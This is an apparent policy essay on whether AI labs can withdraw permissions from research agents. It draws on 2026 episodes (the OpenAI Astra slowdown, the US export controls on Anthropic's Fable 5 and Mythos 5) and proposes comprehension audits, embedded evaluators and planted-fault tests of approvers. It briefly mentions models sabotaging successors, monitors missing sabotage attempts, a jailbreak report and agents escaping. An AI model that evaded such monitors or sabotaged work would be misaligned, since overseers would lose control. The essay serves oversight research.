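Written rules probably made the most difference in the two Astra cases. The framework defined the Critical level that OpenAI could not rule out on 7 August, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But the text did not determine how much work would stop. OpenAI's staff decided that, and they stopped less than the words "halt further development" suggest.

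The incidents had a more immediate effect. OpenAI cut off its models' access to code and the internet right after the breach, well before it had decided on any rating. An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, particularly when the victim is another company. California's suspension of Cruise followed the same pattern.

But the two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI assessed Astra only weeks after the breach, when its staff had good reason to take hacking seriously, and it might have judged the same scores more leniently in June. The incident also shaped the alignment tests that later models had to pass. A rule and an incident may work best together, because the incident makes people willing to refuse what the rule has clearly defined.

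These are only six overlapping episodes from two companies in one year, and the companies wrote most of the accounts. OpenAI chose which test results to publish and summarized an internal safeguards report that outsiders cannot read in full. Neither company has an incentive to publish the arguments of staff who wanted a longer pause or no pause.

Unreported approvals are a bigger gap. A decision to give agents more computing power usually doesn't make news the way a pause or a shelved model does, so the public record contains most of the dramatic refusals but almost none of the ordinary approvals. Nobody can tell from it how often these companies refuse requests, and strong and weak requests can be compared only in the rare case where two successive models got different answers.

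### No refusal over automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic acted on concerns about hacking, security and alignment, and none of these refusals was about AI R&D automation itself. Some of their measures restricted research agents in practice, since an agent in an offline environment under constant monitoring has less autonomy than one with open internet access. But the companies were trying to stop agents from escaping or attacking others, and they did not ask whether agents should be doing so large a share of the research.

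In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra's research skills, the model had to find the causes of 41 real problems in the company's experiments. Each problem had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which was below OpenAI's indicative mark for a High rating in self-improvement. About eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra received that rating at its launch. The rating required no pause, so the model crossed a threshold for AI research without anyone having to decide whether it should do more of it.

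Anthropic's case is less clear because METR's estimate that the company's pace had doubled is uncertain and uses a different baseline from the twofold acceleration in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The delay to pretraining came a few weeks after METR's report. Whether or not the report influenced it, the delay left Anthropic's agents free to continue their research with existing models. The 14-day wait is the only measure from these months aimed directly at AI building AI, and it ends without requiring anyone's approval.

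A more telling change, which got little attention, was that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on the day of Astra's release that this was a first for the company. A checkpoint on agent autonomy would cover such a step. Someone at OpenAI presumably agreed to it, but the company's public account of Astra's safety reviews is mostly about what the finished model might do, and omits who approved the change and what evidence they saw.

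## Whether permission can be withdrawn once a lab depends on AI researchers

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because it already had another flagship model on sale. But a lab that withdraws a permission from its research agents has to find another way to do their work, which gets harder the longer the agents have been doing it. A renewal date is much less useful if the lab loses the ability to manage without the agents before that date arrives.

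### How the same evidence leads to renewal

A small model shows how this changes a reviewer's decision. The reviewer compares the harm expected from renewing the permission with the benefit of continuing plus the one-off cost of switching back to the old way of working. The permission ends only if

harm > benefit + switching cost.

Suppose the hypothetical lab's agents have had their 100,000 GPU-hours a week for six months. The reviewer expects another six months to cause harm of 5 and bring a benefit of 3. If switching back would cause a loss of 1, the reviewer weighs the harm of 5 against 4, the benefit plus that loss, and withdraws the permission. If the loss from switching back has grown to 4, the reviewer weighs 5 against 7 and renews. The agents are as safe as before, but the reviewer will now withdraw the permission only if the expected harm exceeds 7 instead of 4.

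A reviewer deciding whether to withdraw permission is right to count the switching cost, but should look beyond the next renewal, because the lab incurs that cost only once while the harm exceeds the benefit in every period. Suppose that continued use causes 5 units of harm and brings 3 units of benefit every six months, and that the switching cost is 4. Over three periods, the harm is 15 and the benefit plus the switching cost is 13, so the lab should withdraw permission. A reviewer who considers only six months at a time will compare 5 with 7 at every renewal and never withdraw it.

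Shorter authorizations make this worse. Over three months, the comparison is 2.5 against 5.5. Fast progress is a good reason to review permissions often, but reviewers then need to count the harm over the whole time each permission is likely to last.

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the renewal model, the estimate of harm improves while the switching cost rises.

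Collingridge thought control was still possible, and recommended choices that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. The lab's approver can't know in October how much harm the agents will do by March, but can limit how hard it will be to stop them.

### How dependence builds

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already describe losing touch with the work. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, refused to use even autocomplete until recently, but has since told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", according to Hvylya's *Nobody Really Edits Code Anymore*. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that people are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

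These are remarks by individuals, and an experienced engineer doesn't forget how to program in five months. Knowledge of a particular codebase probably fades faster. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop working directly on their systems could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors, and that companies may employ fewer researchers. Colleagues may also know less about each other's work. Anthropic staff now take small requests, such as help with a script, to Claude, and one employee recalled that these requests used to create "a little mutual awareness".

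Some of the code has no human reader. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that there was "really no choice" but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first had produced. roon added that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Automated review may well improve the code, but it doesn't give anyone at the company the knowledge to take the code over.

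The amount of code is another obstacle to withdrawing permission. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers would produce roughly this drop if they wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them.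 About 80% of the changes without detected AI use got a human review, as in 2024.

Labs and investors also come to plan around the speed of AI researchers. In October 2025 Pachocki said OpenAI expected to have AI with the research skills of an intern by September 2026 and of a full researcher by March 2028, The Information reports. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering soon after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American. Investors who pay that much are presumably counting on fast progress. A lab that has promised a model by a certain date, and hired for a pace that only agents can keep up, would miss that date if it stopped using the agents.

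Stopping is even harder when rivals keep going. In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, and Pachocki published an essay on the dangers of this. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Someone that senior can see the danger and still want competitors to slow down too.

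Anthropic's treatment of its competitors suggests how much it values its models as researchers. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company walked back the policy after outside researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post whose author claims only low confidence, interprets the limits as an attempt to stop competitors from using Fable to speed up their work.

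### The export controls of June 2026

The largest test of withdrawing AI models came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The table draws mainly on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

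| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating voluntary tests for frontier models and disclaiming any licensing requirement |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, after telling the government several times that Fable was coming |
| 11 June | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gives officials a report on bypassing the models' safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
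| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but did not explain why the requirement was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

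Officials gave reporters more specific reasons. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (bypassed its safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Another concern was suspected Chinese access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. InfoQ (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release.

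These reasons imply different conditions for ending the controls. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could not strengthen the government's computers.

Anthropic disputed the evidence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted its product back, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

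The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models kept working, so for most users the withdrawal meant going back to a weaker model. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Cisco and the security company Dragos kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview, but Anthropic told the European Union's cybersecurity agency that it would no longer get the access it had been promised.

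The order affected Anthropic's internal research. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, and the order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. They lost access to the models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The order exempted Andrej Karpathy, a prominent Anthropic researcher with a green card, because permanent residents count as US persons, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. It is unclear from public accounts whether Anthropic's American staff kept using the models.

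The controls probably slowed Anthropic's research only slightly. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* cites estimates that 30% to 70% of the company's employees are foreign, and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos made the company's research about 1.55 times faster. A researcher who lost all of that speed-up for 18 days would have fallen about six days behind. The actual delay was presumably shorter, because staff could use the older Claude Opus 4.8.

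### What the episode proves about withdrawal

The 18-day interruption of Anthropic's models shows that government can still take a popular, leading AI model away from its users. Officials cut off access within nine hours of their first ultimatum. Anthropic complied, though it insisted they were wrong and was preparing one of the largest share offerings ever. The models came back in stages, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

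But switching away from Fable was unusually easy, because the public had used it for only three days and still had the older models. The officials who gave the order also didn't bear Anthropic's costs, just as California bore little of the cost of suspending Cruise. A company deciding whether to stop agents that have run its experiments for a year would find switching harder and would bear the costs itself. The government was also trying to control who could use the models, and it didn't restrict the automation of AI research.

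The case that the episode shows arbitrary power is also strong. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress objects that the administration took control of model releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The think tank warns that a president could use the same power to give one political party early access to a new model, or to hold back a company that competes with one his family has invested in. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

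When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included working with the government on standards for future releases. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Four days before lifting the controls, he had let some organizations use Mythos again but kept the power to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

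On 26 June OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that in August five senators asked the administration what standards it applied and how a company could challenge a restriction. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* had already reported that so many foreigners work at the leading labs that applying the same rule to every lab could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all.

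Officials who suspect an urgent danger cannot always wait for a hearing. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed or paused the model. But, as with rubber-stamping, it is hard to tell whether different evidence would have changed the decision. If much weaker models could produce the same exploit, Amazon's report was no reason to single out Fable. An official said that only Anthropic's models had reached the level that worried the government. That would be a more coherent reason, but a filter against one technique did not make the underlying model less capable.

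Like Amodei, the Center for American Progress wants a defined legal process. It proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The government could still act within hours but would have to defend its evidence soon afterwards. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its own agents, letting a safety official suspend a permission immediately and requiring a written justification within a few days.

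### Keeping a way back

Keeping an older model ready is the fallback with the best record so far. It spared Anthropic's customers a complete loss of service in June. A research lab could likewise keep the previous model connected to its tools and check regularly that it can take over the agents' work. This would help if the newest model turned out to be deceptive, but less so if the older model were deceptive too, or if the newest model had written code that the older one couldn't maintain. Changing models doesn't solve the problem of people no longer directing the research.

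A reviewer who can't justify ending a permission completely may be able to withdraw part of it. Suppose full withdrawal would remove 5 units of harm, but the lost benefit and the effort of withdrawal would total 7. If most of the harm comes from letting the agents choose their own experiments, ending only that right might remove 4 units of harm, give up 1 unit of benefit and take 1 unit of effort. The reviewer should then end that right, because 4 is greater than 2. Research teams may offer a token cut to avoid a larger one, so the reviewer should ask how much of the harm each cut removes.

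Graded withdrawal also has some precedent. The Commerce Department returned Mythos 5 to approved organizations before it released Fable, and OpenAI decided case by case which research to resume after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's secret limits on Fable suggest that a company can restrict a model by type of work, though users who don't know about a restriction can't tell why their results are poor. Just Security proposes grading by person, with the strictest vetting for staff who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Employers in other industries have long controlled foreign employees' access to sensitive technology this way.

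A rehearsed shutdown could show a reviewer how disruptive it would be to withdraw the agents, which neither arrangement does. Netflix began switching off its own servers at random around 2010 to make sure its service could survive failures, and Google runs regular disaster exercises. An AI lab could take the agents away from one randomly chosen team for a week each quarter and record what stopped, what broke and how long recovery took. If the lab had ten teams of equal size, this would affect less than 1% of its working time. An outside observer would be useful, because a team that wants to keep its agents has a reason to make the disruption look worse than it is.

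No AI company appears to have published the results of such a drill. OpenAI can stop a research model within seconds, but that does not show how well its researchers would work afterwards. The closest thing to a drill was OpenAI's emergency cut-off in July, which it soon eased, perhaps because its researchers could do little while their models could not run code. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to require tested backup plans and set recovery times, and labs that depend on their own agents have at least as much reason to do so.

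Researchers can also keep practising the work themselves. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of autopilot was weakening their skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly as a backup for satellite navigation. No leading AI lab is known to have a comparable programme. Researchers who work without agents will look slow next to colleagues who use them, so managers would have to set aside time for practice and exclude it from performance reviews.

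With such a programme, a few people with good manual skills could keep essential systems running, find out what the agents had changed and decide what was safe to restart. That makes an orderly stop less disruptive, but the lab still loses speed because these people can't replace the agents' output.

The strictest remedy is to cap reliance by renewing a permission only if withdrawing it would still be practical. In the renewal model, a reviewer who wants to be able to withdraw permission when harm is 5 and benefit is 3 must keep the switching cost below 2. The lab could estimate that cost from its drills and some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time and what the AI systems have permission to do. It might also require that at least two people be able to explain and restart each critical system without the agents.

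No AI company is known to have adopted a cap like this. European financial rules come fairly close. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the EU have had to keep tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support their critical functions, though the rules don't set a general limit on how much a firm may rely on one supplier.

At present, a team that becomes harder to disconnect from its agents improves its chances of having its permission renewed, whether it means to or not. If the permission capped how much the lab could depend on its agents, the same team would risk losing them. Staying under the cap would slow research somewhat every week, which a lab racing its competitors will be reluctant to accept unless those competitors face the same rule. The approver has to set the cap when first granting the permission, because by the first renewal the lab may already depend on its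 agents too much to meet it.

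## Proposals to keep sign-off from becoming a formality

A lab that wants at least two people to be able to explain each critical system has to check whether they can. It also has to check whether its approvers read what they sign and would refuse a worse request. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but AI companies have tried few of them.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning AI researchers much as a university examines a doctoral student. Independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it. Hundreds of agent runs may have gone into the contribution, but whoever directed them and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however little they did by hand.

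The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to answer questions. The auditors grade what people understood when they did the work, so contributors have to say when an answer draws on something they learned later. How much contributors need to know depends on the subject.

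| Tier | Subjects | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team reached its decisions | A thorough grasp |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and proper care |
| Limited | What happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does | No more than the field as a whole knows |

The bottom tier deals with the objection that nobody fully understands large models. It requires at least one person to give adequate answers about each important aspect in the other two tiers.

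A team can pass, pass on condition that it closes a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the auditors have verified a remedy. After repeated failures, the unit's authorization to release anything is suspended and it must roll back affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal, whereas a European drug company can keep selling while it waits for a decision.

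In one of the paper's two fictional cases, an auditor questions a team whose system tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an aborted run could win. The team fails the audit, although a colleague had reviewed every change to the code.

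In the other case, an engineer draws a wrong conclusion from a test but passes the audit because they can explain their reasoning. The audits test understanding and leave errors of judgement to other procedures. That is a large gap for a decision on agent autonomy, because a team may understand that its monitor misses half of all sabotage attempts and still ask for ten times the budget.

The evidence that researchers need such a test comes from open-source AI projects, where reviewers now write far fewer comments per line of code. The figures for heavy automation are more worrying. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. In early 2024, someone other than the author reviewed about half of these accounts' changes. By spring 2026 that had fallen below 30%, while the accounts' share of all merged changes had risen from 5% to 15%.

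These figures have several weaknesses. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume, without checking whether they used AI. In projects that were active throughout, the review rate fell only to about 40%. Among other contributors, changes with traceable AI use were about eight percentage points less likely to get a review, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their output. AI use was traceable in only 17% of changes, and many tools leave no trace, so the comparison group certainly contains AI-written code. Human review is becoming less common in these projects, but the study did not measure whether anyone had stopped understanding the code.

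No lab has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten deserved to fail. If only one in twenty did, a 90% chance would require 45 audits. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the lab staff's, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. That is very little time for a company with thousands of employees. Delaying a release because of a failed audit could be very expensive, but audits that never delay anything would have little force.

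Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if every team passed, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. The auditors could find out by also examining a few people who had read the documentation but taken no part in the work. If those people passed too, the audit would need harder questions.

The audits could still become a formality. One knowledgeable person per subject is enough, and the company proposes who attends, so a lab could keep a few people who are good at explaining the code while everyone else stopped reading it. Auditors may summon other contributors and disregard people who had no role in the work, but this helps only if they actually do so. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers more careful, though in the flight experiments accountability worked better on students than on professional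 pilots.

The audits are also limited because they question the people who did the work, who may not be the ones who approve more autonomy. The hypothetical lab could extend them to whoever approves the use of 100,000 GPU-hours a week. An auditor might ask what the monitors missed last quarter and why the team believes its reviewers can handle ten times as many alerts, and an approver who can't answer shouldn't sign. The questioning would take about an hour. It would catch an approver who hadn't read the file, but not a board that knew the answers and felt unable to refuse.

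### Evaluators inside the company

The company decides what an outsider sees on a one-day visit, so the outsider cannot choose which experiment to examine. Comprehension audits therefore need people with long-term access, such as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could also serve as the kind of permanent review staff that the better state sunset programmes had.

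Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also sabotage its successor long before release, and much of the risk depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo stands to gain if companies accept this argument, because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still sound, because the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

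Anthropic has gone furthest. In September it hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October it began giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories it defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

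METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR thought the sample was too small and criticized the framing of the questions. It also objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could read five passages missing from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

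The disagreement continued after METR got deeper access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The arrangement doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or reconsider when an evaluator reaches such a finding. A lab could give the finding more force by suspending the agents' permission until the approver had answered it in writing.

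Outsiders also have trouble checking the evaluators. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the speed of the company's research, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but not whether it supports the conclusions. The open publication Cotra calls for is especially hard in automated research, because the best evidence often describes the methods a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

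*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers another form of payment. It has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a government and have legal authority.

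The objection about revocable access is the strongest, because an evaluator who fears losing access may soften a finding without being asked. METR's published disagreements suggest it has kept its own judgement so far, but they had little effect on Anthropic, since no release depended on them. A better test would come if METR found something that should stop Anthropic from using a model it badly wants to use.

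Legal authority doesn't guarantee independence either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it had supervised banks. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors had become too deferential to the banks.

Changing who hires and pays the evaluator may help more. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of them, paid the auditors from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the repeated measurements,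 and pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from a research agent. The results are still a good reason to have a public body assign AI evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

American policy has not got that far. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Earlier that month, Anthropic had acknowledged that embedded evaluators had no standards for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled source of funding. The company has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

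Office space for a few evaluators costs a frontier company almost nothing, and evaluators on site can read the evidence as researchers produce it, which should shorten reviews. Trade secrets and a shortage of qualified people are bigger obstacles. If many companies look for evaluators at once, some will hire people who cannot follow the research. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports.

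### Planted faults

An approver is little use, however well informed or independent, if they would make the same decision whatever they were shown. A lab can test for this by planting a request that the approver ought to refuse. Undercover investigators test airport screeners in a similar way, and in 2015 the American press reported that they had got mock weapons or explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting the bags that screeners normally stop could not have revealed this failure rate, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through.

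Bodkin and colleagues note that the sabotage tests Chan and colleagues propose would mostly test automated monitors. A lab could also test people by slipping faulty experiments into the work they review.

Planting faults also lets a lab estimate how many real ones reviewers miss, a method programmers have called error seeding since the 1970s. Suppose the lab plants 20 faults in its agents' code, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 genuine ones. The reviewers caught 60% of the planted faults, so if genuine faults are equally hard to find, there were about 50, and about 20 remain. A model that deliberately hid a flaw would presumably make it harder to find than the planted ones, so the estimate is a minimum.

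Chan and colleagues also propose that companies review defects discovered late, recording how serious each one was, how long it went unnoticed, and how much human and automated review the work had received. They would consider it a serious warning if AI made more of the high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. They expect these retrospectives to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. The results also come late and leave out flaws that nobody has found, whereas planting faults produces results within days.

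The same method can measure a board's rubber-stamping by the gap between its approval rates for sound requests and for planted bad ones. A board that approves 18 of 20 sound requests (90%) and one of five bad ones (20%) has a gap of 70 percentage points. A board that approves every request has a gap of zero, and so, on average, does one that refuses half of all requests at random, although its record looks much stricter.

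In the hypothetical lab, an embedded evaluator could take the team's real request for 100,000 GPU-hours and replace one page of the safety results. The real page might show that the monitor caught 96% of sabotage attempts, while the substitute shows 52%. After the board votes, the evaluator reveals the switch before anyone changes the budget, and the board votes again on the original request.

Putting a fault in a real request is a better test than inventing a request, because the team is waiting for an answer and the chief executive may want one that week. After the first vote, the evaluator asks each member who voted to approve to state the monitor's result, to distinguish approval due to inattention from approval under pressure.

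A few tests are weak evidence of how a board usually behaves. The table gives 95% limits on the share of such requests that a board would refuse.

| Planted requests | If the board refuses none, its refusal rate is below | If it refuses all, its refusal rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |

A lab can't give ten planted requests to a board that decides only four requests a year. Five companies could run two tests each and pool the results, but these would describe boards in general and might hide one very bad board. A single test can still be worth running, because if a board approves a tenfold budget increase despite a plainly failed evaluation, the lab has good reason to review the board's other approvals without waiting for statistical proof.

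Each test adds one vote and perhaps a few days' delay. It also deceives people who are making a serious decision, so board members should agree to the method in advance without knowing when a test will come. Suspecting that a fault was planted would do little harm, since members should refuse a request with a failed safety test whether or not they think the failure is real. The tests are more likely to become a ritual because a lab plants faults so obvious that any board would notice them. An outsider should therefore choose the faults, make some of them subtle and publish the results for each level of difficulty.

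### Written reasons, published refusals and a second signature

Asking an approver for written reasons takes almost no effort, but reasons are easy to produce after the fact. Reactor licensing staff repeated the owners' applications almost word for word, and a language model can now write a persuasive page in seconds. The approver should instead write down, before the team runs its safety evaluation, which results would lead to a refusal. This causes no delay because it happens before the results exist.

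Medical research offers some evidence for fixing the test in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by an American public institute. A benefit was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. A lab's approver could still set a standard that no request could fail, which is a reason to have an embedded evaluator read the standard first.

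There is no public record of ordinary approvals. To address this, a company could report each quarter how many requests for more agent autonomy it had approved, reduced or refused, and how many its teams had withdrawn. These counts would reveal few secrets, and the company could publish details of refused experiments a year later. However, teams might inflate their requests. A team that wanted 100,000 GPU-hours could ask for 200,000, and the board could report that it had cut the request in half.

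An approver with no stake in the schedule is hard to find. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and employees of AI companies often own shares that may lose value if a release is late. Anthropic says outside evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. A lab could apply the same rule to its own approver and give that person a fixed salary and term.

Such a person might refuse too many requests, because they would lose nothing by delaying. The lab could give them two weeks to answer and let the chief executive overrule them in writing, with a copy to the board of directors and the embedded evaluators. If the two weeks passed without an answer, the agents would stay at 10,000 GPU-hours, and the team could complain to the board. The chief executive could still approve any request, but would have to take personal responsibility for it.

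The lab could also require two bodies to approve each request. If each independently refuses 60% of weak requests, together they stop 84%. But if each also wrongly refuses 10% of sound requests, together they refuse 19%. Real committees are rarely independent, because they read the same summary and each may assume the other has checked the details. Before the Challenger launch, several levels of management signed off, and the senior officials did not know about the constraint Mulloy had waived.

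A second signature is most useful when the two bodies answer different questions using different evidence. In the lab, the safety team could judge how the agents behave, while the monitoring staff judge whether they can handle ten times as many experiments. If both reviews start on the same day, the lab waits only for the slower one. Stopping should take only one signature, so if the monitoring staff report that they can no longer keep up, the agents should go back to 10,000 GPU-hours that day, whether or not the safety team agrees.
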